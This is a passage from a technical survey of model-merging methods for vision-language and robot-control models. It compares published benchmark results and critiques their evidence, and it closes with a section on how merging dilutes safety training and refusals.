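Chen and colleagues then tried to locate the two abilities by replacing parts of one layer at a time. They first put the original Llama 3 weights back into LLaVA. Restoring an early layer lowered accuracy on general image questions more than restoring a late one, which suggests that LLaVA's visual training mainly changed the early layers. Restoring the original weights also raised accuracy on maths questions, so the visual training had apparently weakened the model's reasoning somewhat.

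Next they put LLaVA's own weights back into the merged model. This undid the improvement in maths mainly when the weights were restored in about the fifth layer or later, and it had little effect on general questions. They conclude that the early layers handle perception and the middle and late layers handle reasoning.

In a third test, Chen and colleagues overwrote a layer's weights with a constant, which in effect disables the layer. Disabling early-to-middle layers of LLaVA lowered its scores by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on maths. After merging, disabling almost any layer lowered the maths score more than before, and they infer that merging had spread reasoning across the whole network. But the merged model's maths score was also higher to begin with, so it could fall further. Early layers also feed all the later ones, so damaging them would hurt most tasks regardless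 of where the relevant skill was stored.

The restoration tests are better evidence because they swap in working weights. But they cover only one model, and the finding did not lead to a clearly better merge. Leaving five of LLaVA's layers unmerged raised the MathVision score from 14.8% to 15.1% and lowered the mostly-text MathVerse score from 30.7% to 29.6%. Any benefit from protecting the early layers is more likely to appear in perception tests, which this comparison left out.

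### Coding from images

Merging in a coding model can help a vision-language model turn a screenshot into a web page or a chart into the program that draws it. In *VisCodex*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) merged a coding model from the OpenCodeReasoning family into the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 for the coding model and chose 0.3 based on the merged model's score on MMCode, a test of programming problems with images. Since 0.3 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have done better. For the 33B version, they used 0.15 without a search.

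They then fine-tuned the merged backbone on 598,000 coding examples. The scores below come after both steps.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VisCodex-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design2Code, visual details | 83.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| ChartMimic, visual details | 39.5 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| MMCode | 5.3 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| InfiBench-V | 54.0 | 72.1 | 79.9 |

(The 7B and 8B labels refer to models of the same size; the larger figure includes the vision encoder.)

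Most of the improvement on ChartMimic probably comes from fine-tuning, because the training data included 210,000 pairs of charts and code. MMCode is closer to the coding specialist's existing skills, but the training data also contained 129,000 algorithmic problems. The comparison with the original Qwen2.5-VL therefore shows that merging and fine-tuning work well together, but not how much the merge contributed. To measure that, a developer would give the unmerged model the same fine-tuning. Averaged over all the tests, VisCodex-33B improved from 67.6 to 72.3, less than the smaller model, which improved from 51.4 to 68.8.

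### Scoring answers about images

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train other models and to pick the best of several answers. Most reward models take only text, because human judgements of text are easier to collect.

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) merged a text reward model into Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Both models come from Llama 3.1 8B. The merged model took its vision parts from the vision-language model and its output layer from the reward model, since only that layer produces a score. Its shared layers and token embedding tables combine weights from both models.

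They tested the reward model in two ways. In VL-RewardBench, it chose the better of two answers about an image, so guessing scores 50%. In the other test, the vision-language model wrote eight answers to each question and the reward model picked one. The questions came from TextVQA, which covers text in photographs, and MMMU-Pro, which is university-level. In the "describe, then score" row, the vision-language model described the image in words for the text reward model.

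| Method | VL-RewardBench (%) | TextVQA, best of eight (%) | MMMU-Pro, best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Vision-language model | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| Text reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Describe, then score | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 |

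Both parent models scored below chance on VL-RewardBench, while the best merge scored nearly ten points above it. This is a stronger result than the maths gains, because neither parent could do the task. The merge needed both the vision-language model's ability to process images and the reward model's ability to evaluate responses. Without the image, the best merge's score fell from 59.7% to 44.5%, which confirms that it was using the image.

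On MMMU-Pro, however, the merges scored barely above chance, and every one scored higher without the image. The text of those questions may be enough to judge the reasoning, in which case the image features only add noise.

The coefficients explain much of the improvement in scores that Li and colleagues credit to the more advanced methods. In the weighted average, the coefficients had to sum to 1, while task arithmetic gave both parents the same coefficient, which could be as high as 1. Removing the limit on the sum raised the VL-RewardBench score by 6.9 points, and adding DARE raised it by another 1.8. These merges also worked with far larger coefficients than the maths merges did, so 0.1 is not a general rule for vision-language models.

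### When reasoning improves and perception gets worse

The main failure is a merged model that reasons at greater length but perceives images less accurately. Huang and colleagues tested both abilities. Their perception tests were TextVQA, SEED-Bench (multiple-choice questions about images) and POPE, which detects invented objects by asking whether a named object is in a picture. Their six reasoning tests include MathVista, MathVerse and MMStar, and they prompted every model, including the unmerged one, to reason step by step on all six.

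The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B after merging with each of two reasoning specialists by task arithmetic. The scores are averages over the reasoning tests and the perception tests.

| Specialist's coefficient | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, perception | OpenThinker3, reasoning | OpenThinker3, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmerged) | 47.4 | 82.9 | 47.4 | 82.9 |
| 0.1 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 82.8 |
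| 0.15 | 26.9 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 82.3 |
| 0.2 | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 81.5 |

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.15 ruined the merged model. OpenThinker3 did much less damage at the same coefficients. This may be because DeepSeek trained its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on maths, while OpenThinker3 started from the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. Subtracting ordinary Qwen2.5 from the DeepSeek model would leave all the extra maths training in its task vector, so 0.15 of that vector could be a much larger change to the weights.

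At 0.1, the DeepSeek merge shows the trade-off on some tests. Scores rose by 0.6 points on MMStar and 2.0 on R1-OneVision, while TextVQA fell by 1.6. But scores also fell by 2.7 points on MathVista and 3.4 on MathVerse, probably because a model has to read a diagram correctly before it can reason about it. Accuracy on ChartQA, which asks about charts, fell from 86.2% to 72.9%, a larger drop than on TextVQA or POPE. Developers should therefore test perception on the kinds of images their users will supply.

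In *FRISM*, the best task-arithmetic merge beat the unmerged model's average reasoning score for only two of the seven model pairs, by about 1.5 points each time. One pair was Qwen2.5-VL-32B and QwQ-32B, and the other included the older LLaVA-NeXT.

#### Separate coefficients for each pattern

FRISM tries to avoid the trade-off by giving different parts of the specialist's task vector different coefficients. It splits each task matrix by singular value decomposition into simple patterns, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and gives every pattern its own gate gᵢ, a number between 0 and 1:

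W_merged = W_V + λ(g₁σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + g₂σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

W_V is the vision-language model's matrix, and λ, set between 0.1 and 0.2, is the largest coefficient any pattern can have. The method trains only the gates, using photographs and questions from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own pictures, and it doesn't need the correct answers. One part of the training objective penalises any change to the original model's answers. The other part rewards large gates, because without it the best solution would be to add nothing.

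Huang and colleagues' theory shows what this objective selects. If the patterns do not affect one another, the approximate cost of pattern i is

½hᵢλᵢ² − αλᵢ²‖Bᵢ‖²,

where λᵢ is its coefficient, Bᵢ is the pattern, hᵢ is how sharply it disturbs the visual answers, and α is the weight on adding more. Both terms grow with λᵢ², so the best coefficient is zero when hᵢ is above 2α‖Bᵢ‖² and the maximum when it is below. FRISM thus keeps large patterns that leave vision alone and drops those that disturb it. Nothing in the objective measures reasoning. The method assumes that whatever it can add harmlessly will help.

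FRISM improved on task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the DeepSeek specialist, its reasoning average was 49.4, compared with 47.4 for the unmerged model and 46.4 for the best task-arithmetic merge, and its perception score was 83.0. Across all seven pairs, it beat the best single coefficient by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Part of this lead may be due to the range of coefficients tried for the plain merges, which began at 0.1. FRISM's gates start at one half, so with λ at 0.1 its starting coefficient is 0.05, which is below that range.

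Huang and colleagues ran a control experiment that partly answers that objection. They used the same objective to train a single gate for each layer, which allowed smaller coefficients but could not separate the patterns. This version scored 47.9, so about 1.5 points of FRISM's two-point gain came from treating the patterns separately. Training the gates took about half an hour on one GPU. The ChartQA score still fell by 1.6 points, perhaps because damage to chart reading hardly shows up on everyday photographs.

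### Choosing layers, neurons or directions

Other methods are also designed to add only the useful part of a specialist. They all change the size of the update as well as its content, so each needs to be compared with plain merging at its best coefficient.

#### IP-Merging

Hu and colleagues call their method IP-Merging, for "identify" and "project". It compares the strongest input direction of each task matrix in the specialist with that of the matching matrix in the vision-language model, and merges only the matrices where the two directions are similar. It then rescales each chosen specialist matrix so that its singular values have the same sum as those of the vision-language model's matrix, and projects it onto that matrix's input directions.

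The software cannot be using the projection formula exactly as published. The formula weights the directions with numbers that sum to 1, and in a matrix with 4,096 directions no weight can exceed about 0.002. It also applies the weights twice, which would shrink the update to almost nothing. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the scaling.

Hu and colleagues found that merging Qwen2-Math into Qwen2-VL-7B by task arithmetic cut TextVQA accuracy from 83.8% to 37.9%, while IP-Merging kept it at 84.0% and raised MathVista accuracy from 55.4% to 60.2%. The difference between the methods depends heavily on the merging coefficient. Chen and colleagues merged the same two models with a small coefficient, and MathVista accuracy fell by only one point, from 61.2% to 60.2%. Their unmerged model also scored higher than Hu and colleagues' merged one, so differences in prompting or scoring between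 the two studies are as large as the gain from IP-Merging.

Two experiments used task arithmetic to merge InternVL3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The TextVQA score fell from 81.9% to 18.9% in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but only from 82.2% to 81.8% in Huang and colleagues', which used small coefficients. Huang and colleagues also tested IP-Merging on seven model pairs. Its average reasoning score was higher than that of the best task-arithmetic merge for four pairs and lower for three. It never beat the unmerged model by more than 0.4 points.

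Rescaling can also do harm. It shrinks the specialist's update when that update is larger than the vision model's, as it was for LLaVA, but enlarges it when the vision model has moved further from the base. Huang and colleagues blame this enlargement for a collapse when they used IP-Merging to add OpenThinker3 to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. IP-Merging generally protects against a badly chosen coefficient, but there is little evidence that it reliably beats a well-chosen one.

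#### Shared neurons

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, looked for neurons that a language model and a vision-language model both use to reason. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and count it as active if removing it changes the model's output by more than a threshold. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on written maths problems and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both.

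Two models with a common ancestor would be expected to have a large overlap, and some neurons matter for any text. Comparing this overlap with the overlap on ordinary conversation would show how much of it concerns reasoning. Cui and colleagues also switched off the shared neurons in three vision-language models. Accuracy on MathVista fell to zero, a much larger drop than when they switched off the same number of random neurons. But many MathVista questions are multiple-choice, so even guessing should score above zero. The zeros, like DARE's on GLUE, therefore suggest that the models could no longer write a usable answer.

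Their merging method, SNRF (shared neuron low-rank fusion), subtracts the vision-language model's weights from the specialist's, keeps the strongest patterns in the difference, and adds a fraction β of them at the shared neurons only. Cui and colleagues report better maths scores with perception largely intact. The overlap and switching-off experiments do not test whether the choice of neurons produces this result, and a small β also protects perception. A direct test would add the same patterns at all neurons, or at an equal number of random ones, with β tuned separately for each. Without that comparison, the neuron evidence gives no reason to expect SNRF to work better than merging with a tuned coefficient.

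The studies also disagree about where in the model reasoning is located. The shared neurons that Cui and colleagues found are mostly in the attention layers' key matrices, with clusters in both early and late layers. For LLaVA, IP-Merging selected mainly feed-forward matrices from layer 17 onwards, which fits Chen and colleagues' account better.

#### Selective transfer of reinforcement-learning updates

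Ji and colleagues start from the observation that the gap between a reasoning specialist and a vision-language model has two parts. If V is the vision-language model's backbone, R the specialist, and B the checkpoint from which the specialist's reinforcement learning began, then

R − V = (B − V) + (R − B).

Only R − B contains the changes from reinforcement learning. A weighted average of R and V also adds some of B − V, which moves the backbone's weights back towards those of a model never trained on images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, adding 5% of B − V by itself lowered the MathVista score slightly, from 75.0% to 74.7%.

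The paper's method, Selective-RL, keeps only the strongest pattern in each matrix of the update R − B and scales it up to the length of that matrix's full update. In the typical matrix, this pattern held 18% of the update's squared size, so the method makes it about 2.4 times as long. The table compares ways of adding the update to Qwen3-VL-8B. Every merge also includes 5% of B − V, and all but one use a coefficient of 0.05 for the update.

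| What the merge adds | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmerged model) | 75.0 | 42.0 |
| Whole update | 76.7 | 45.3 |
| Whole update, each matrix enlarged by Selective-RL's factor | 77.6 | 46.5 |
| Strongest pattern at its original length, coefficient tuned to 0.5 | 78.5 | 47.9 |
| Strongest pattern, stretched (Selective-RL) | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| Random pattern of the same length | 74.1 | 40.9 |
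| Weakest pattern, stretched to the same length | 73.1 | 39.6 |

These controls address the coefficient more directly than those in the other studies. Ji and colleagues tried seven non-zero coefficients for the whole update, from 0.01 to 1, and even the best, 0.05, did not close the 4.3-point gap. The random patterns show that length alone does not help. Perception barely changed, with a POPE score of 86.8% after merging and 86.9% before. Unlike LLaVA with Dart-Math, the merged model gave slightly shorter answers, averaging 430 tokens instead of 460.

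The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On MathVista, it was 3.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.4 for Idefics2, and Idefics2 did slightly better with the whole update on two of the five tests. The update also has to be computed from the right starting checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues used an earlier one, Qwen3-VL's MathVista score dropped from 81.0% to 77.8%.

One result in the coefficient sweep is hard to believe. At a coefficient of 1, the formula gives B plus the stretched patterns, so all the backbone's attention and feed-forward matrices come from the text-only side and keep none of their visual training. This merge still scored 75.2% on MathVista, slightly above the intact vision-language model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of only 0.15 halved Qwen2.5-VL's score on the same test. The two experiments used different models and specialists, but the discrepancy is large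 enough to justify reproducing the sweep before relying on the 4.3-point gain.

Selective-RL's recipe is also nearly the reverse of ResMerge, which relies mainly on everything except the strongest pattern. Both could be right, because ResMerge combines several reasoning models whose strongest patterns compete, while Selective-RL adds only one reasoning model. A developer with a single specialist model can try merging either the whole update or only its strongest patterns, each at a few coefficients from 0.01 to 0.2, and compare each merge with the unmerged model on reasoning and perception.

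## Merging vision-language models with each other and with robot-control models

Merging vision-language models with each other can combine visual skills, such as reading charts and locating objects, and often works well. Robot-control models are vision-language models trained further to output movements. Merging them usually fails completely unless the method protects the weights that produce actions.

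### Combining visual skills

In *OptMerge*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from five kinds of training data: geometry, charts, text in images, general questions about images, and grounding, in which a model gives the coordinates of the object that a phrase describes. They trained five parents from each of two models. They fine-tuned all the weights of InternVL2.5-1B, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen2-VL-7B, which was only pretrained. They used low learning rates and a single pass through the data to keep the parents close to their base models, which makes merging easier.

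The table gives average scores over ten tests. For the second row, each test uses the parent trained for it.

| Model | InternVL2.5-1B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.7 | 21.8 |
| Separate parents | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Plain average | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| TIES | 56.7 | 61.2 |
| TSV-Merge | 54.4 | 60.6 |
| Iso-C | 54.8 | 26.7 |
| OptMerge | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| Joint training on the same data | 57.7 | – |

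On InternVL2.5, OptMerge had a retention of 0.98 and kept about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning, while task arithmetic kept half. The plain average had a higher chart score than the base model but scored lower overall because it damaged grounding. On RefCOCO, a grounding test, it scored 52.6, compared with 71.7 for the base model.

On Qwen2-VL, most merges beat the individual parent models, but those parents were weak. The geometry parent scored 42.5 on MathVista, below the base model's 47.9, and the parent trained on general questions read charts better than the chart parent. The base model scored nearly zero on several tests, probably because it had not learned to answer in the expected form. Each parent learned part of that general skill, and merging combined what they had learned.

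Wei and colleagues conclude that merging can surpass joint training, but in their only comparison using the same data, joint training was 0.2 points ahead. This is effectively a tie, since two more correct answers on the small MATH-Vision test would close the gap. For Qwen2-VL, they compared the merges with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which had different training data and averaged 62.2. They also report that OptMerge took 13 minutes on InternVL2.5, compared with 25 hours for joint training, but the 13 minutes exclude training the five parent models.

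#### How OptMerge works

OptMerge builds on an earlier method, WUDI, which looks for the merged task matrix τ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(τ − τᵢ)τᵢᵀ‖² / ‖τᵢ‖².

Training changes a linear layer by adding multiples of its inputs to the rows of its weight matrix. The rows of τᵢ therefore roughly record parent i's training inputs, and the formula penalises differences from that parent on those inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives RegMean's solution with a suitably scaled τᵢᵀτᵢ in place of the input matrix XᵀX, so the method needs no data.

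LoRA task matrices cover few directions, which leaves much of τ undetermined, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. On Qwen2-VL, WUDI scored 58.7, below the plain average. Starting from the plain average and using a simpler optimiser raised the score to 63.1. OptMerge also drops the weaker patterns in each task matrix, but this added only 0.2 points.

#### Public models and other senses

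Wei and colleagues also merged four public models derived from Qwen2-VL, which specialised in maths, Pokémon, PDF conversion and Vietnamese. The task arithmetic merge averaged 65.3 on the same ten tests and the OptMerge merge averaged 66.7, compared with 63.2 for the best parent. However, the tests do not cover Pokémon or Vietnamese, so the merges may have lost those skills.

Merging can also combine models that take different kinds of input. In one experiment, three models built on the language model Vicuna-7B, one each for images, audio and video, kept their own encoders and projectors, and only their language backbones were merged. On questions about videos with sound, the best single model scored 64.1, while the models merged with TSV-Merge and OptMerge scored 67.3 and 67.0. The merged models received all three inputs and the single models only one, so the result confirms that a merged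 backbone can use several kinds of input but does not measure how much merging reduced performance on each.

### Keeping adapter directions stable

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced RobustMerge, a method for merging the LoRA adapters of vision-language models, under the name CoPA-Merging in *Parameter Efficient Merging for Multimodal Large Language Models with Complementary Parameter Adaptation*. They argue that adapters interfere mainly by turning one another's update directions, rather than by having opposite signs. Weak directions are the easiest to turn. For example, adding a perpendicular change of length 0.5 turns a vector of length 4 by about 7° and a vector of length 0.5 by 45°.

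The method tries to preserve the main directions and strengthen the weak ones in three steps:

1. Set the smallest entries of each adapter's matrices, B and A, to zero.
2. For each row of A, divide the total absolute size before trimming by the total after trimming. Multiply that row's contribution to BA by the result, to make up for what trimming removed.
3. Divide each of these scales by the sum of the corresponding scales for all the adapters, so that tasks with more training data do not dominate.

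For example, if a row of A is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and trimming keeps the two largest entries, the scale is 1.0/0.7, or 1.43. If eight adapters have similar scales, the third step gives each about an eighth of its original weight. The developer then adds the adapters and multiplies the sum by a shared coefficient.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA with adapters for eight tasks, including captioning, grounding and science questions. They report that it improved on existing methods by 3.4% on those tasks and by 4.5% on four tasks that no adapter had learned. Their evidence for why it works is less direct. Removing the smaller half of an adapter's singular values barely changed its score on its own task, so it is unclear why strengthening weak directions should help that task. The scales also come from the entries of A rather than from the singular values.

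### AdaMMS: merging different architectures

Two vision-language models can be built on the same language model but differ in structure. CogVLM, for instance, has a second copy of many backbone weights for processing image features, while LLaVA uses the same weights for images and text. *AdaMMS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for such pairs and first maps each weight in one model to its counterpart in the other. The merged model keeps the first model's architecture and vision encoder. Both language backbones must still descend from the same pretrained model.

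AdaMMS directly matches the weights that both models inherited from the language model. If both models have an extra copy of the same weight, it merges those copies with each other. If only the first model has an extra copy, the paper's main text maps it to the second model's ordinary weight, but the appendix leaves it unmerged. In a merge of LLaVA into CogVLM, the choice between these two rules affects most of the weights that process images.

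After mapping, AdaMMS takes a weighted average, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. To choose α without labelled data, it builds merges at values from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, runs each on 100 test inputs, and picks the value whose answers differ least from those at the two neighbouring values. This assumes that answers change slowly near the peak score because scores do. But answers can also be stable at a poor setting. The method also cannot choose α = 0, the unmerged model, because that value has only one neighbour.

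Du and colleagues merged LLaVA-OneVision into Qwen2-VL and reported an average score of 70.4 over eight tests. This is only 0.6 points above Qwen2-VL, the better parent, though they emphasise the 3.4-point gain over the parents' average. They chose α separately for each test, so matching this score requires switching between several merged models. A single merge at α = 0.1 would have beaten Qwen2-VL by about 0.3 points. Merging LLaVA-1.5 into CogVLM gained 1.6 points over CogVLM, mostly from one test.

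Some visual skills declined much sooner than others as α increased. Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, the Qwen2-VL merge's score barely changed on MMMU, a test of university-level questions (50.1% to 50.0%), but fell from 84.1% to 59.1% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. A developer who chose α using only MMMU would miss the decline in reading.

### Merging robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, a widely used example with 7 billion parameters, outputs these movements as tokens. Other models have a separate network, called an *action expert*, that turns the backbone's hidden states into movements.

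In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on a different part of LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. The parts test spatial relations, different objects, different goals and longer tasks. Before merging, the four models succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on average. Merging all their weights by task arithmetic produced a model that never succeeded.

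To find the cause, they merged one component at a time and took the rest unchanged from each task's own parent model. They merged with Iso-CTS, a variant of Iso-C that also keeps some task-specific directions.

| Merged component | Average success (%) | Success on long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Output layer | 73.6 | 49.6 |
| Vision encoder | 47.4 | 8.4 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 44.2 | 6.6 |
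| Language blocks | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The language blocks were the main problem. Merging the vision encoder also cut average success by 29 points and nearly eliminated success on long tasks, although Fu and colleagues describe this loss as slight.

#### Conflict and depth

They then merged progressively more of the language model's 32 blocks, starting with the one nearest the input. They took the remaining blocks from the parent for spatial tasks and tested the result on those tasks. With up to 8 merged blocks, the model still succeeded about 80% of the time. Performance fell sharply as they merged more, and beyond 21 blocks the model never succeeded.

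Fu and colleagues conclude that conflict grows with depth because later blocks are more specialised for their own tasks. However, each step of this experiment merged one more block, deeper than the last, so depth and the number of merged blocks increased together. The same curve could appear if merging any block did equal damage and the model could tolerate only a limited total. Merging only the last 8 blocks, then only the first 8, would distinguish the two explanations.

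Tests of action experts give the depth account some further support. In VLA-Adapter, a smaller robot-control model, action experts trained on different tasks had moderately similar weights in the early blocks but much less similar weights in the last ones. Merging all the weights gave a success rate of zero, even with the task masks described below. Leaving only the last block of the action expert unmerged raised average success to 23.1%. These experts were trained from scratch, so mismatched hidden units may also contribute.

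#### The MergeVLA remedy

MergeVLA keeps part of the model separate for each task. It starts with a merged task vector, τ_merge, for the backbone. For task m, a mask keeps a merged weight change only where

|τ_m| > λ|τ_merge − τ_m|,

and returns all other weights to their base values. The default λ is 0.6. In the earlier four-weight example, adding the two task vectors gives (0.15, 0.30, 0, 0.20). The masks reduce this to (0.15, 0, 0, 0.20) for task A and (0, 0.30, 0, 0) for task B. Task B therefore no longer receives A's large changes to weights 1 and 4.

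Fu and colleagues also redesigned the action expert. They removed its self-attention layers, which they believe build up task-specific differences from block to block, and changed a gate so it could no longer reverse the backbone's signals. MergeVLA averages the expert's early blocks but keeps a separate final block for each task. At the start of an attempt, a router uses the first camera images and the instruction to choose a mask and a final block.

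With TIES, MergeVLA succeeded on 90.2% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 96.7% for separately trained models of the same design. The masks seem to matter most for the backbone, since adding them to the failed OpenVLA merge raised success from zero to 62.4% without a redesign. On a real robot arm, the TIES merge and the separate models both succeeded on 90.0% of attempts across three tasks, with 20 attempts at each task.

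A harder test combined three robots doing three different tasks. With the last two blocks of the action expert kept separate, the TIES merge never passed a physical block from one arm to the other. Keeping the last three separate raised success on that task to 38%, close to the parent model's 46%. This suggests that the number of blocks to keep separate depends on the robots and tasks. Keeping more blocks separate also makes MergeVLA less of a pure merge, because each task effectively runs a slightly different network.

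### Restoring language to a robot-control model

Training a vision-language model to control robots can destroy its ability to describe images. For example, the robot-control model π0.5 might repeat a single word many times when asked to caption a scene. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore this ability by merging the vision-language model PaliGemma with two of its robot-control descendants, π0-FAST and π0.5.

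Their method treats PaliGemma as the base model and, like FRISM, learns a separate coefficient for each singular pattern of a task matrix. Each coefficient can take any value between 0 and 1. The training objective rewards correct captions and actions, and penalises departures from PaliGemma's language outputs and the robot model's action outputs. Training uses 5,000 captions written by PaliGemma and 5,000 predictions from the robot model, all based on LIBERO scenes. Learning the roughly 380,000 coefficients took about three hours on one GPU.

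In the table, ROUGE-L measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of a human-written caption, and VQAv2 consists of general questions about images. The LIBERO column averages three parts of the benchmark and excludes the long tasks.

| Model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | VQAv2 (%) | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| π0-FAST merge, coefficient 0.3 | 14.6 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
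| π0-FAST merge, coefficient 0.7 | 5.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST merge, coefficient 0.9 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| π0-FAST merge, DARE | 10.4 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST merge, SLERP | 9.9 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST merge, learned for each pattern | 18.6 | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π0.5 merge, learned for each layer | 28.1 | 38.2 | 4.3 |
| π0.5 merge, learned for each pattern | 29.5 | 48.7 | 90.2 |

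No uniform coefficient preserved both language ability and robot control. At 0.3, the merge regained less than half of PaliGemma's caption score and could not control the robot. At 0.9, its language output was still poor, and it had already lost most of its success on LIBERO. The learned merge of π0.5 kept almost all of its parent model's success and most of PaliGemma's language ability. The π0-FAST merge recovered much less language ability, possibly because that model produces words and actions through the same output layer.

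The two π0.5 merges give the fairest comparison, because both learned their coefficients from the same data with the same objective. Using one coefficient per layer recovered nearly as much captioning ability as using one per pattern, but the success rate fell to 4.3%. Having a separate coefficient for each pattern therefore mattered much more for actions than for captions.

The learned coefficients were close to zero for the strongest patterns and higher for the weaker ones. In a related test, Aissi and colleagues used only the strongest patterns of each matrix. The success rate was zero with 16 patterns, 64% with 256, and above 90% only with 1,024 or more. Robot training seems to spread what the model learns across many weak patterns, so methods that keep only a few strong ones are likely to fail here.

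The method performed worse on RoboCasa, a harder set of simulated kitchen tasks. Average success fell from 78% to 65% for π0-FAST and from 51% to 45% for π0.5. Every merge with a fixed coefficient scored zero.

### Why actions break so easily

Merging usually makes image classifiers somewhat less accurate, but it often reduces a robot model's success rate to zero. Accumulating errors, the need for precise outputs and larger weight changes may all contribute, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of any one of them.

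A classifier gives one answer per image, but a robot has to act many times in a row, and one bad movement can leave it in a position that its training never covered. A merged model with a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step would complete only about 13% of 200-step tasks, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is 0.134. The steep drop in performance on long tasks after merging OpenVLA's vision encoders is consistent with errors accumulating this way, but those tasks were also the hardest for the separate parents. Accumulation is probably not the only cause either. The π0.5 merge with one coefficient per layer had about ten times the action-prediction loss of the merge with one per pattern, so its individual predictions were already much worse.

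Fu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that robot control also needs more precise outputs than language does. Grounding is a useful comparison because it also requires numerical outputs. Plain averaging badly damaged grounding on InternVL2.5, but on Qwen2-VL the merged model scored higher than the grounding parent, so a need for precise numbers does not by itself make merging fail. The comparison is imperfect because grounding tests accept boxes that are slightly off, whereas a gripper that misses by the same proportion may drop the object. Checking whether failed merges output near misses or meaningless movements would help settle the question.

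Aissi and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between PaliGemma's weights and those of the robot-control models trained from it was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest. These figures compare the full weights, not the task vectors, so they imply that robot training changed the weights a great deal. If the original and fine-tuned weight matrices have similar norms, the difference between them has a norm more than half that of the original. Removing even a tenth of such a change may be enough to disrupt control.

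But for these models, which directions a merge changes matters more than how far it moves from the robot model. By the same calculation, the π0-FAST merge with a coefficient of 0.9 lies only 3° to 4° from π0-FAST, yet its success rate was 11.7%. The learned merge had a cosine similarity to π0-FAST of about 0.88 to 0.93, an angle of 22° to 28°, and it succeeded 71.4% of the time. It mostly preserved the weaker patterns that control seems to need.

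## What happens to safety training when models are merged

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training changes the weights just as any other fine-tuning does. Merging can therefore shrink the change or push against it. Suppose one parent has a safety change s and the other n − 1 parents lack it. Their plain average is

θ_merged = θ₀ + (1/n)s + (1/n)(τ₂ + … + τₙ).

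Only 1/n of the safety change remains, and the other task vectors may contain changes that oppose it. In the invented example below, one of the four parents is safety-trained. The score measures how strongly a model tends to refuse a harmful request, and a score of z gives a 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) chance of refusal. For simplicity, the example assumes that weight changes add directly to the score.

| Model | Refusal score | Chance of refusing |
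|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2 | 12% |
| Safety-trained parent | −2 + 6 = 4 | 98% |
| Average with one parent that doesn't affect refusals | −2 + 6/2 = 1 | 73% |
| Average with three such parents | −2 + 6/4 = −0.5 | 38% |
| The same, but one of the three lowers the score by 4 | −2 + 6/4 − 4/4 = −1.5 | 18% |

Halving the safety change leaves most refusals in place, but quartering it loses most of them.

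The outcome is different if every parent was fine-tuned from a model that already refuses harmful requests. The safety change is then part of θ₀, and no choice of coefficients dilutes it. Refusals weaken only if a task vector counteracts them. This can happen by accident. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training.

### Refusals after merging

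In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that using ordinary methods to merge models fine-tuned for particular skills into a safety-trained model made it less safe. Their remedy is to generate synthetic safety data and optimise the merge on it, but a developer has to repeat this for each new merge.

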